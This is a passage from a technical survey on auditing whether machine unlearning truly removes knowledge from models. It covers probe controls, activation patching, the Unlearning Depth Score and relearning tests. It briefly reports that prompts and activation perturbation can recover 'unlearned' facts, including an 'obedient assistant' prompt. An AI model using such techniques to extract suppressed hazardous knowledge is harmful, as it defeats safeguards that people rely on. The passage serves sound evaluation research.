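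More specific controls can still help with such a split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state taken partway through a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. Success depends on how far into the reasoning the state was taken, so a probe could score well by recognizing its position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. An auditor could similarly shuffle genre labels among authors from the same country to check whether a probe detects anything beyond the country.

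*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, says that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. Even if that is right, selectivity doesn't show whether the information came from the forget set, which an unlearning audit has to establish. For example, a retain-only model's activations may encode an author's likely nationality, and a probe may use it to guess the genre.

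### Information that is present and information that a probe can use

It might seem better to skip the probe and measure the mutual information between the activations and the answer. But the model computes its activations $h$ from the question $q$, and with the weights fixed, processing an input can't add information about the answer $Y$ that the input didn't already carry:

$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;q).$$

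If each of TOFU's 200 authors had one of four equally common genres, an author's name would carry the full 2 bits of information about the genre, because anyone with a list of each author's genre could look it up. The activations of any model that gives each name a different vector would carry the same 2 bits, so the original, unlearned and retain-only models could all get the same score.

A model that knows a property of its input, such as a text's genre, makes that property easier for a probe to read. Suppose an input consists of two independent signs, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is their product. A logistic probe on the two signs can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%. If a layer multiplies the signs and stores the product, the same kind of probe can read the label perfectly. The mutual information between the probe's input and the label is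 1 bit in both cases.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that does change. They first choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readouts, such as all logistic probes, and measure the uncertainty that remains after using the best one:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\right].$$

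Here $f[h](Y)$ is the probability that readout $f$ gives to the right answer. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best guess that ignores the activations:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid h).$$

In the example with two signs, usable information rises from 0 bits to 1. The residual bits that Goel and colleagues estimated with pairs of logistic probes are closer to usable information than to plain mutual information.

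This definition doesn't fully prevent the probe from memorizing labels either. With only 200 authors, a linear probe can usually fit arbitrary labels, so the usable information would be the full 2 bits even for a retain-only model. An auditor must therefore test the probe on new authors or measure how much it had to learn from the labels.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count it. They imagine a sender who transmits the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. One version of their code sends the labels in blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The first block uses a fixed code costing $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, use its probabilities to encode the next block, and refit it after each one:

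$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after block $i$. A short total means that the probe needed few labels to start predicting well.

Without a probe, sending the genres of 200 authors takes 400 bits. Suppose the first 20 take 40 bits, and the probe then assigns a probability of 50% to each remaining author's correct genre. The other 180 take one bit each, for a total of 220. A probe that only memorizes can't predict the next author's genre, so it doesn't reduce the total as long as each author appears once. Voita and Titov tested this method on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a neural probe that had low selectivity at its default settings, and report that the method works without tuning the probe. For an audit, the sender would transmit the retained authors' genres first, and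 the auditor would compare how many bits the forgotten authors' genres take with the unlearned and retain-only models.

### Controls for an unlearning audit

The most important control is still the retain-only model. It needs a separately trained probe, because two models may store the same information in different directions. Everything else should be the same, including the training facts, the amount of training and the method for choosing a layer, so that memorization and clues in the question help both probes about equally.

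The auditor should also keep all questions about one person on the same side of the split. WMDP questions aren't grouped by person, so the auditor should instead keep questions on the same topic together, such as those about a particular pathogen.

A text-only baseline measures how well a classifier can do from the wording alone. The auditor trains a classifier on simple features of the text, such as word counts, and tests it on the same questions as the probe. It helps to give the classifier only the answer options, without the question. If it still scores 32% on four options, where chance is 25%, the options themselves contain clues to the answer, perhaps because correct ones tend to be longer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticizes control tasks and proposes a related remedy, which is to compare an activation with a control function, a simpler function of the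 same input, such as a word vector that ignores context.

To check the procedure, the auditor shuffles the training labels, refits the probe, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the average accuracy isn't close to chance, there is probably a mistake, such as test questions in the training set. The spread of these scores also shows how much accuracy can vary by luck.

### An invented audit of 400 questions

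In this invented example, an auditor tests an unlearned model on 400 four-option questions, 20 about each of 20 forgotten authors. The auditor trained the probe on other authors. It gets 136 questions right, or 34%, when guessing would give 25%. If the questions are independent, the standard error under guessing is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75/400}$, or 2.2 points, and so

$$z = \frac{0.34-0.25}{0.0217} \approx 4.2.$$

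Luck would produce a score this high less than once in 10,000 audits.

The same kind of probe then gets 124 questions right on the retain-only model, or 31%. Across both models the average accuracy is 32.5%, which gives the difference a standard error of 3.3 points:

$$z = \frac{0.34-0.31}{\sqrt{0.325\times0.675\times\left(\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{400}\right)}} \approx 0.9.$$

Two thirds of the apparent knowledge also appears in a model that never learned the facts. The remaining 3 points may be noise, because a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

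The comparison doesn't show that the unlearning worked either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about $-3.5$ to $+9.5$ points. An audit with 400 independent questions has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9 points. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same probability would take around 3,800 questions.

The auditor can run a more sensitive test by comparing the two probes question by question. Suppose they disagree about only 30 questions, of which the probe on the unlearned model gets 21 right and the other gets 9. The totals are still 136 and 124, but the test depends only on the disagreements, and $z = (21-9)/\sqrt{30} \approx 2.2$. Readers cannot calculate this if the auditor publishes only the two percentages.

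Picking the best layer by its test score, instead of using separate development questions, can inflate these results considerably. If an auditor tried 32 layers of a model with no relevant information, and the results were independent, the best layer would score about 29.5% on average. The chance that at least one layer passed a one-sided test at the usual 5% level would be 81%. The gap between the models can be inflated in the same way, since the largest of 32 gaps produced by noise alone would average about 7 points. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the real effect is smaller, but a 3-point gap from the best of 32 layers would still be weak evidence.

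The 400 questions also cover only 20 authors, and the results for one author's questions are likely to be similar. If the probe recognizes that an author is Chilean, it may get several related questions right together. With $m$ questions per author and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, $n$ questions are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 reduces 400 questions to 138 and the $z$ of 4.2 against guessing to 2.4. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls to 1.6, and even the claim that the probe beats guessing becomes doubtful. The auditor can allow for this by resampling whole authors instead of single questions when estimating the uncertainty. Twenty more authors would help more than 20 more questions about each existing one.

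### What probes find in retrained models

Gao and colleagues reported several scores, including the retain-only score of 77.35% for CIFAR-10. The table shows how accurately their probes recognized the forgotten classes in each setting.

| Images and network | Forgotten classes | Probe on original | Probe on retain-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 of 10 | 94.02% | 77.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 of 10 | 94.00% | 67.33% |
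| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1 of 100 | 75.00% | 85.20% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10 of 100 | 75.90% | 60.94% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1 of 200 | 60.80% | 46.40% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20 of 200 | 66.08% | 30.36% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ViT | 1 of 10 | 98.17% | 97.71% |

In every setting, probes on the retain-only network correctly classified images from the missing classes far more often than chance. Accuracy was lower when more classes were left out of training, probably because the networks had fewer related images from which to learn useful features.

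The last row shows how a retrained model can be a poor reference. To retrain this network without the forgotten class, Gao and colleagues started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with many of the same kinds of objects, and repeated only the fine-tuning. The original and retain-only networks differ by less than half a point, so a probe can barely show whether unlearning removed anything.

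In one setting, the probe did better on the network that had never seen the class, by 85.20% to 75.00%. That result covers five classes and varied considerably between them, so it may be chance. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) gives a mathematical example of how such a result could be real. Each input contains a simple shortcut that always matches the label and a more complicated pattern, the product of two signs. The product matches the label in the retained examples and contradicts it in the forgotten ones, and the data are scaled so that these effects cancel overall. A model trained on all the data learns the shortcut and never the product. A model retrained without the forgotten examples relies mainly on the product, even if those examples were a tiny share of the data. A linear probe could then read the product from the retrained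 model but not from the original.

They also looked for gained and lost features in a vision network, after removing 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. A "feature" here is a pattern of responses across images that recurs in independently trained networks. For each feature $t$ of the retrained networks, $w_t$ is its strength and $\rho_t$ is its best correlation with any pattern in the unlearned networks. The share of the retrained features that is missing from the unlearned networks is

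$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2 d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}, \qquad d_t = \sqrt{1-\min\left(1,\rho_t/\gamma\right)^2},$$

where a correlation of at least $\gamma$ counts as a full match. They compared sets of 20 training runs, because a feature in one run may be absent from the next. Retraining had removed and added features in comparable amounts. On the forgotten images, none of the eight unlearning methods came close to the retrained features, although most did well on standard output tests.

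One of their checks shows how much a probe's training data matters. They replaced each network's final layer with a new one trained only on the retained classes, and accuracy on the forgotten classes fell to zero for every method, even Influence Unlearning, whose own outputs still identified those classes 100% of the time. The new layer couldn't learn to predict the forgotten classes because its training data didn't include their labels. A probe that judges whether an answer is right doesn't have this limitation, because "right" and "wrong" mean the same thing for an author who wasn't in its training data.

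A retrained baseline from one laboratory may not be valid for another laboratory's experiments. Yong, Ong and Chan (*Erased, but Not Gone*, 2026) also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without one class and fitted a linear probe with all the labels. Their probe recognized the missing class 45.14% of the time, compared with 77.35% for Gao and colleagues' probe. The difference is too large to be explained by the choice of class, since Gao and colleagues' results varied by only about 5 points between classes. Yong and colleagues started from a network pretrained on other images and trained the probe for only 10 passes through the data. They also describe measuring accuracy on the forget set, which was part of the probe's training data.

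Whether several methods appear to have removed the knowledge depends on the baseline. Four methods that reduced output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero or nearly zero had probe accuracies between 70.24% and 83.38%. All four accuracies are at least 25 points above that of Yong and colleagues' own retrained network, but three would suggest successful forgetting if compared with Gao and colleagues' baseline of 77.35%. The retrained model therefore has to come from the same training recipe as the unlearned model, and the auditor has to fit the probes for both models in the same way.

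An unlearned network can also match a retrained one in probe accuracy while its activations differ. SCRUB's probe accuracy was 46.02%, less than a point above retraining. Yong and colleagues compared the activations with a measure called CKA, which is high when two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. They trained ten retain-only networks with different random seeds to see how much CKA varies by chance. On the forgotten images, pairs of these retrained networks scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. SCRUB averaged 0.52 against them, lower than the original network's 0.58. An eleventh retrained network showed no detectable mismatch on five of their six measures and was inconclusive on the sixth, so the test doesn't reject every network.

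A model can differ from a retrained one without retaining the forgotten knowledge. UNSIR's CKA was 0.017, but it also got only 27.55% of the retained images right, so much of the mismatch is damage. In a proof, Yong and colleagues also take a retrained model and add one constant vector to its activations for everything in the forget set, in a direction that the final layer ignores. A linear readout can detect the shift. In a language model, such a shift could show that a question belongs to the forget set, but it would be the same for every forgotten author, so it couldn't reveal Montenegro's genre.

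### Auditing without a retain-only model

When developers added the knowledge by fine-tuning, an auditor may be able to repeat only that stage from the released base model, as Yong and colleagues suggest. For knowledge from pretraining, the auditor could instead use similar facts that the model can't have learned. An audit of facts about novelists, for example, could use the same kinds of facts about novelists who published their first books after the training data ended. The probe's accuracy on these newer authors estimates how well it can predict the answers from the wording alone. Made-up names with randomly assigned genres wouldn't work, because they lack the real connection between names and genres that the control is meant to measure. The two groups may still differ in fame or nationality, so the auditor should check that a text-only classifier does about equally well on both.

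An older language model, trained before the forgotten material existed, can be a stronger text-only baseline than word counts because it can use general knowledge to rule out implausible answers. But differences in how two models were trained can greatly change a probe's score even when neither has the knowledge, so a small gap between the older model and the unlearned one would be weak evidence about whether the unlearned model kept the knowledge.

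The original model is usually available for comparison, but it can't show whether a probe's accuracy comes from knowledge or clues. If accuracy falls from 60% on the original model to 34% on the unlearned one, the unlearning removed a lot of what the probe could detect, and the remaining 34% could still come from either. If the two scores are equal, the probe has detected no removal, though it may have relied on clues in both models.

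Without a retain-only model for comparison, a probe that beats a text-only classifier is weaker evidence that the knowledge remains, because general language ability could explain the difference. For this reason, it is hard to interpret the slightly above-chance scores of Li and colleagues' linear probes on RMU.

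## Whether the model can use what a probe reads

When a probe beats its retain-only control, the unlearned model's activations contain information about the forgotten facts, but the model may be unable to use it. The information may have no effect on the output of the model's final matrix, as in the invented model with three tokens. Under a middle position between the behavioral and representational views, information counts as the model's knowledge only if the model's own computation can turn it into an answer.

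An auditor who takes this view can count a suppressed fact as remaining knowledge, even though a generation test may miss it, but not a pattern that only a probe can interpret. If an unlearned model never gives the answer, the auditor can't tell from its output what it could do with the information. They have to remove the information, strengthen it or move it into another model, and then check how the output changes.

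### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. They deleted a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and checked whether it still predicted the right words. If accuracy doesn't change, the model wasn't relying on the property at that point, even if a probe can easily read it.

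To delete a property, they trained a linear probe to predict it and removed the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so they repeated the deletion until a linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. This removed up to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Deleting that many dimensions does damage regardless of what they encode, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

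| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but deleting this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. BERT clearly used part of speech. Deleting grammatical relations cut its word-prediction accuracy to 7%, but this is weak evidence that BERT used them, because deleting random directions had nearly the same effect. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion, although six properties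 are too few to rule one out.

In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than random deletions did. A model may therefore make some use of information in one task that it ignores in another.

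Later layers can also rebuild a property that was deleted from an earlier one. When the researchers deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that amnesic probing assumes the chosen information can be removed cleanly.

Suppose a probe can read Carmen Montenegro's genre from the unlearned model in the invented example, and the auditor deletes the directions the probe uses. If the probability of historical fiction falls from 0.004 to 0.001, the same as in the retain-only model, the model was using that information. If it stays at 0.004, the extra probability came from something else. But if the unlearned model already gave the answer only 0.001, there would be no extra probability to remove, and deletion couldn't distinguish a fact the model suppresses from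 one it can't use.

### Strengthening what remains

The opposite intervention amplifies the information to see whether the old behavior returns. Lu and Ji (2026) did this in *Association Restoration Test* with image classifiers that had learned a shortcut. In SpuCoDogs, one of their datasets, 10,000 training photographs show small dogs indoors and only 500 show them outdoors, with the proportions reversed for big dogs. A classifier trained on these photographs learns to judge a dog's size partly from the background. Unlearning here aims to break that association, and its success is usually measured by accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of size and background has the lowest accuracy.

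Within each class $c$, Lu and Ji found the direction $u_c$ that separates the average features of indoor and outdoor photographs. Before computing it, they removed half of the component that separates the two classes from each other. They then exaggerated each test image's position along that direction:

$$h' = h + \beta\left[u_c\cdot(h-\mu_c)\right]u_c.$$

Here $h$ is the image's feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average of these vectors over its class, and $\beta=2$ triples the image's distance from that average along $u_c$. The classifier's own final layer then labels the changed features. If that layer no longer uses the background, its accuracy should barely change.

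Within each class, linear probes identified the background 95.1% of the time in the ordinary classifier and 95.2% on average in seven classifiers treated to remove the shortcut. Probe accuracy also barely changed on the other two main datasets. But amplification restored the shortcut much more in some treated classifiers than in others. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in SpuCoDogs.

| Training or treatment | Before amplification | After amplification |
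|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.4% | 2.0% |
| Retraining on balanced data | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| GroupDRO | 85.6% | 74.8% |
| DFR | 86.0% | 74.6% |
| JTT | 83.0% | 71.6% |
| SSD, adapted | 64.6% | 43.6% |
| NegGrad+, adapted | 70.6% | 34.4% |
| SalUn, adapted | 68.0% | 23.6% |
| SCRUB, adapted | 55.8% | 10.0% |

GroupDRO, DFR and JTT, which are methods for making classifiers rely less on shortcuts, lost about 11 points each, while the four adapted unlearning methods lost between 21 and 46. On CelebA, a dataset of faces in which hair color correlates with gender, the same three methods lost 24 to 27 points, so their advantage depends on the data.

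Amplifying random directions, or directions computed from shuffled background labels, lowered accuracy by 1.2 points or less on average, so the effect is specific to the shortcut. Its size depends heavily on how much of the class-separating component Lu and Ji removed. On CelebA, the average drop was 38.7 points when they removed none of it, 32.2 when they removed half, and 1.9 when they removed all of it. Some of the drop may come from pushing images straight towards the wrong class, but a check suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Amplifying the class-separating direction itself lowered CelebA accuracy by 24.0 points, but it raised the rate of errors that follow the shortcut by only 1.5 points, compared with 17.6 for Lu and Ji's direction.

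They also took the NegGrad+ classifier and retrained only its final layer, on both normal and amplified features. On SpuCoDogs, amplification then reduced performance by 4.4 points instead of 36.2, although the features were unchanged. This retraining removed nothing according to the representational view, but it largely succeeded according to the middle position, because the classifier could no longer easily use the shortcut.

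Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a related intervention on language models in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* Their method, ActPert, adds random noise to the input vectors for the forgotten subject's name so that the model can't properly recognize it. ActPert then takes the difference between the normal activations and the average noisy ones, which represents what the name contributes, and adds it back while the model writes its answer.

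ActPert's results were mixed. After gradient ascent on facts about 30 famous people, a Llama model's answers scored 0.27 on ROUGE without ActPert and 0.54 with it, higher than with any of the prompting methods tested. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, ActPert raised the score from 0.57 to 0.65, but a prompt telling the model to play an obedient assistant raised it to 0.78. In one TOFU test, the score was 0.50 without ActPert, 0.59 when the researchers perturbed layer 12, and 0.39 when they perturbed layer 6. That test used only 16 questions, so the gain at the best layer could easily be due to chance.

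### The Unlearning Depth Score

To compute their Unlearning Depth Score, Lee and colleagues run the original and unlearned models on the same text and replace activations in the original model with those from the unlearned model, a technique called activation patching. They use the original model because it retains the facts and hasn't been trained to suppress them.

The auditor first splits each reference answer into a lead-in, such as "predominantly writes in the genre of", and the words that state the fact, such as "historical fiction". The auditor then runs the original model on the question and full answer, and records the log-probability $s_t$ the model assigns to each of the fact's $T$ tokens.

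Next, the auditor runs the retain-only model on the same text and copies its activations after layer $\ell$, but only at the positions that predict the tokens of the fact. These replace the original model's activations at the same places, and the original model's remaining layers finish the computation. If $s_t^{R,\ell}$ is the new log-probability, the average drop is

$$\Delta^{R}_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s_t^{R,\ell}\right).$$

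A large drop means the original model's activations at that layer contain information about the fact, and the retain-only model's activations lack that information. Lee and colleagues keep only layers where the drop is more than 0.05, because smaller drops are mostly noise.

The auditor then repeats the procedure with activations from the unlearned model to get $\Delta^{U}_\ell$. If unlearning removed the fact, its activations should hurt the original model's predictions as much as the retain-only model's do. If the fact is intact, they should do almost no harm. The share erased at each layer is

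$$E_\ell = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta^{U}_\ell}{\Delta^{R}_\ell},\,0,\,1\right),$$

where "clip" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. The score for one question is an average that gives more weight to layers with a larger $\Delta^{R}_\ell$:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{R}_\ell E_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{R}_\ell}.$$

Without the clipping, the score for a question would be the total drop caused by the unlearned model's activations divided by the total drop caused by the retain-only model's. The score for the whole model is the average over questions, where 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means it is erased to the level of the retain-only model.

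In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the correct answer is "historical fiction", but the unlearned model had learned to prefer "I don't know". The table gives results for some layers and, for comparison, the share erased according to the logit lens.

| Layer | Drop, retain-only activations | Drop, unlearned activations | Share erased, patching | Share erased, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
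| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

At layer 15, the retain-only activations reduced each token's probability to about 18% of its original value, while the unlearned model's activations reduced it to about 65%. Over all layers, the depth score was 0.209 and the logit lens score was 0.801. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the middle layers' activations, so the fixed vocabulary matrix decoded them incorrectly, but the original model's later layers could correct for the shift.

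The score can also vary between kinds of question. In a model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know", the score averaged 0.624 on 21 yes-or-no questions, but below 0.05 on each of names, titles, biographical details and descriptions. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a yes or no, but has nothing to do with a person's name. Another possible reason is that a retain-only model can often guess a yes-or-no answer. That would make $\Delta^R_\ell$ small, so even a slight drop would be a large share of it.

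### Twenty metrics on the same models

Lee and colleagues compared the depth score with 19 other metrics, using Llama-3.2-1B models and TOFU's forget10. They measured how well each metric separated 30 models trained on data that included the forget set from 30 trained without it, using the AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

They also tested whether each metric was stable when they compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, and when they trained it on the forget set for one epoch (one pass through the data). If a metric changes from $m$ to $m'$ under compression, its stability is

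$$Q = 1-\frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|}.$$

For relearning, they compared the change $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ in the unlearned model's score with the change $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ that the same training causes in the retain-only model's:

$$R = 1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}-\Delta_{\text{ret}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}|+|\Delta_{\text{ret}}|}.$$

| Metric | What it measures | AUC | Compression ($Q$) | Relearning ($R$) |
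|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Written answer | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Probability | Probability of the answer | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.642 |
| Truth ratio | Right answer against wrong ones | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| CKA | Similarity of activations | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |
| Logit lens | Vocabulary reading of each layer | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Depth score | Patching into the original model | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |

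The written answer did much worse than the truth ratio, which needs no access to activations. This is good evidence for using probabilities when they are available, especially to compare right and wrong answers. The evidence for looking inside the model is weaker. With 30 models in each group, an AUC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap between 0.947 and 0.971 could easily be chance. CKA also did worse than ROUGE, so access to activations doesn't guarantee a better test.

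None of the 20 metrics is a trained linear probe. The logit lens is the closest, but it can fail where a probe fitted to the unlearned model would succeed, so the comparison doesn't show how the probe criterion would have ranked. Unlike ROUGE, probability and the truth ratio, the depth score uses the original and retain-only models for reference. The logit lens in this test used them too, so it is the fairest baseline for judging what patching adds.

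The truth ratio does poorly on relearning. Its $R$ of 0.234 is what a metric would get if one model's score changed about 7.5 times as much as the other's. For the depth score's 0.900, the factor would be about 1.2. Lee and colleagues want a metric to stay stable because they want it to measure stored knowledge that brief training doesn't alter. But an auditor who wants to know what a model discloses needs a metric that changes when the model starts answering again. How well the depth score predicts that change is a separate question. The $R$ values also cover different sets of models, because Lee and colleagues calculated each metric's $R$ only on the unlearned models that the metric had classified as successful.

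The AUC test used 60 models trained with or without the facts, none of which had been unlearned. It shows that the depth score can detect ordinary knowledge, but it doesn't show that the score is accurate when unlearning has distorted a model's activations. The threshold of 0.77 that best separated the two groups may not suit unlearned models either. Lee and colleagues used other measures to pick the best version of each of eight unlearning methods, and only two of these models scored above 0.77.

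The same people developed the metric and designed this evaluation, which used one benchmark and a model with 1 billion parameters. They also checked the depth score, but not the other 19 metrics, on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. At all three sizes, models that had never seen half of the forgotten facts scored between 0.46 and 0.50, close to the desired score of 0.50.

### What the receiving model contributes

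The original model already stores the fact that Montenegro writes historical fiction, so it may supply the answer itself. Patching replaces activations only where the model is about to output the fact, leaving its activations for the question in place, so later layers can attend to the author's name and retrieve the genre again. The first stage corrects for some of this, because the original model can also attend to the name when it receives the retain-only model's activations.

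The correction fails if the unlearned model's activations contain a better hint than the retain-only model's. Suppose unlearning has broken the link between Montenegro and her genre, but the model still represents her as a familiar author. The retain-only model was never trained on text about her. The original model might therefore recognize her more easily from the unlearned model's activations and fill in the genre from its own weights. The depth score would then be low even though the unlearned model had lost the fact.

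Another worry is that, because the unlearned model is a modified copy of the original, its activations may fit the original's later layers better than a separately trained model's would, regardless of what the unlearned model knows. Lee and colleagues' check at different model sizes suggests that the effect is small. Knowledge alone would predict a score of about 0.10 for a separately trained model that had seen 90% of the forgotten facts. The score was 0.153 at 1 billion parameters and 0.101 at 8 billion.

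Damage to the activations can also look like erasure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that patching can put a model into states that never arise in normal use, and recommends control tests that patch in unrelated activations. If an unlearning method filled the activations with noise, the original model would fail to predict the answer when they were patched in, and the depth score would be close to 1. Because the score is clipped, over-unlearning gets the same score as perfect unlearning. Lee and colleagues recommend also checking the model's general performance.

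The score also requires a retain-only model. Without one, the auditor can run only the second stage and average the drops. On 150 unlearned models, the average drop gave almost the same ranking as the full score (rank correlation 0.994). An auditor could use it to choose between unlearning methods for WMDP, but it has no natural upper limit, so it can't show whether even the best method removed enough knowledge.

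Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, moved information in the other direction, from the original model into the unlearned one. They studied 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and OLMo models after unlearning well-known concepts. Part of each layer, called the MLP, adds up a large set of stored vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input:

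$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

On a common account of how these models store facts, the vectors $v_i$ hold the knowledge and the coefficients $m_i$ determine how much of each vector the model retrieves. Hong and colleagues restored one or the other to its original values, five layers at a time, and measured how much closer this brought the model's token scores to the original model's, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Restoring the vectors gave less than 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last few layers gave 0.8 or more, and also restoring the output of the attention components raised the peak above 0.9. They conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve the knowledge but did not erase it.

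The result for the vectors is good evidence that changes to them did not suppress the answers. The result for the coefficients is harder to interpret. The original model computed them before unlearning, so copying them into the unlearned model may also transfer the answer.

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) copied a single activation vector from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on all of TOFU into a retain-only model, at the position where it predicts the next token. The retain-only model predicted 61% of the answer tokens for the forgotten authors on its own, and all of them with the copied vector. Since it had never learned these facts, the missing answers must have come from the vector. This result is almost guaranteed at the last layer, because hardly any computation remains, but for many tokens copying the vector at an earlier layer was enough.

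Kim and colleagues copied activations from a model that still had the knowledge, but an auditor could use the same design with the unlearned model as the source. If the retain-only model then wrote "historical fiction" much more often than it does alone, its own weights couldn't have supplied Montenegro's genre, and this would remove the main objection to the depth score. A failure would be harder to interpret, because unlearning may have changed the format of the activations so that the retain-only model can't use them. A success would still not satisfy the middle position taken literally, because another model's layers would have produced the answer. The unlearned model's own later layers would have to produce it, as the classifiers' own final layers did in Lu and Ji's test.

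## Whether decodable information predicts later recovery

If an unlearned model still stores a fact, a little more training, called relearning, may be enough to make the model write it again. Auditors can use relearning to check the results of the other tests. A probe can find a fact that the model never writes, and patching can show that a different model can use it, but after successful relearning the unlearned model writes the answer itself.

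### Training on some facts and testing on others

Any model can learn an answer from its training data, so the auditor has to test on facts absent from the relearning data. In TOFU, the auditor might train the model on questions about 2 of the 20 forgotten authors and then ask about the other 18, including Carmen Montenegro. The training wouldn't mention her genre, but it could undo a general tendency to withhold answers about forgotten authors.

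The auditor also gives a retain-only model the same training. That model may improve too, because it learns the style of the answers or a pattern that several authors share. If $T$ is the set of facts used for training, $V$ the set kept for testing, and $\theta_U$ and $\theta_R$ the weights of the unlearned and retain-only models, then

$$\text{excess recovery} = \text{Acc}_V\left(\text{Train}(\theta_U, T)\right) - \text{Acc}_V\left(\text{Train}(\theta_R, T)\right).$$

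*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to define resistance to relearning. In one experiment, image classifiers unlearned a set of unusual airplane photographs, which reduced their accuracy on those photographs to around 50%. The researchers then trained the classifiers only on the retained images. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100% with many of the unlearning methods, but stayed at 50% for a network retrained without those photographs. The difference must therefore come from something the unlearned networks had kept. There was no such difference with typical photographs, presumably because a network can classify those correctly without having seen them.

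*Project Write Up*, a small unreviewed project, ran a similar test on TOFU with 1-billion-parameter Llama models. The table shows the probability of the correct answer to questions about forgotten authors who were not in the relearning data.

| Starting model | Before relearning | After training on 2 authors | After training on 10 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 0.116 | 0.092 | 0.037 |
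| NPO | 0.206 | 0.458 | 0.316 |
| RMU | 0.001 | 0.260 | 0.366 |

The retain-only model got slightly worse, so ordinary learning doesn't explain why the unlearned models improved. But the RMU model started far below the retain-only model, and some of its gain only reversed over-unlearning. After training on two authors, it had gained 0.259 but scored only 0.168 above the retain-only model. The formula therefore compares scores after relearning instead of gains. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also warns that gains are hard to interpret when models start from different scores.

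### Pretrained facts and invented birthdays

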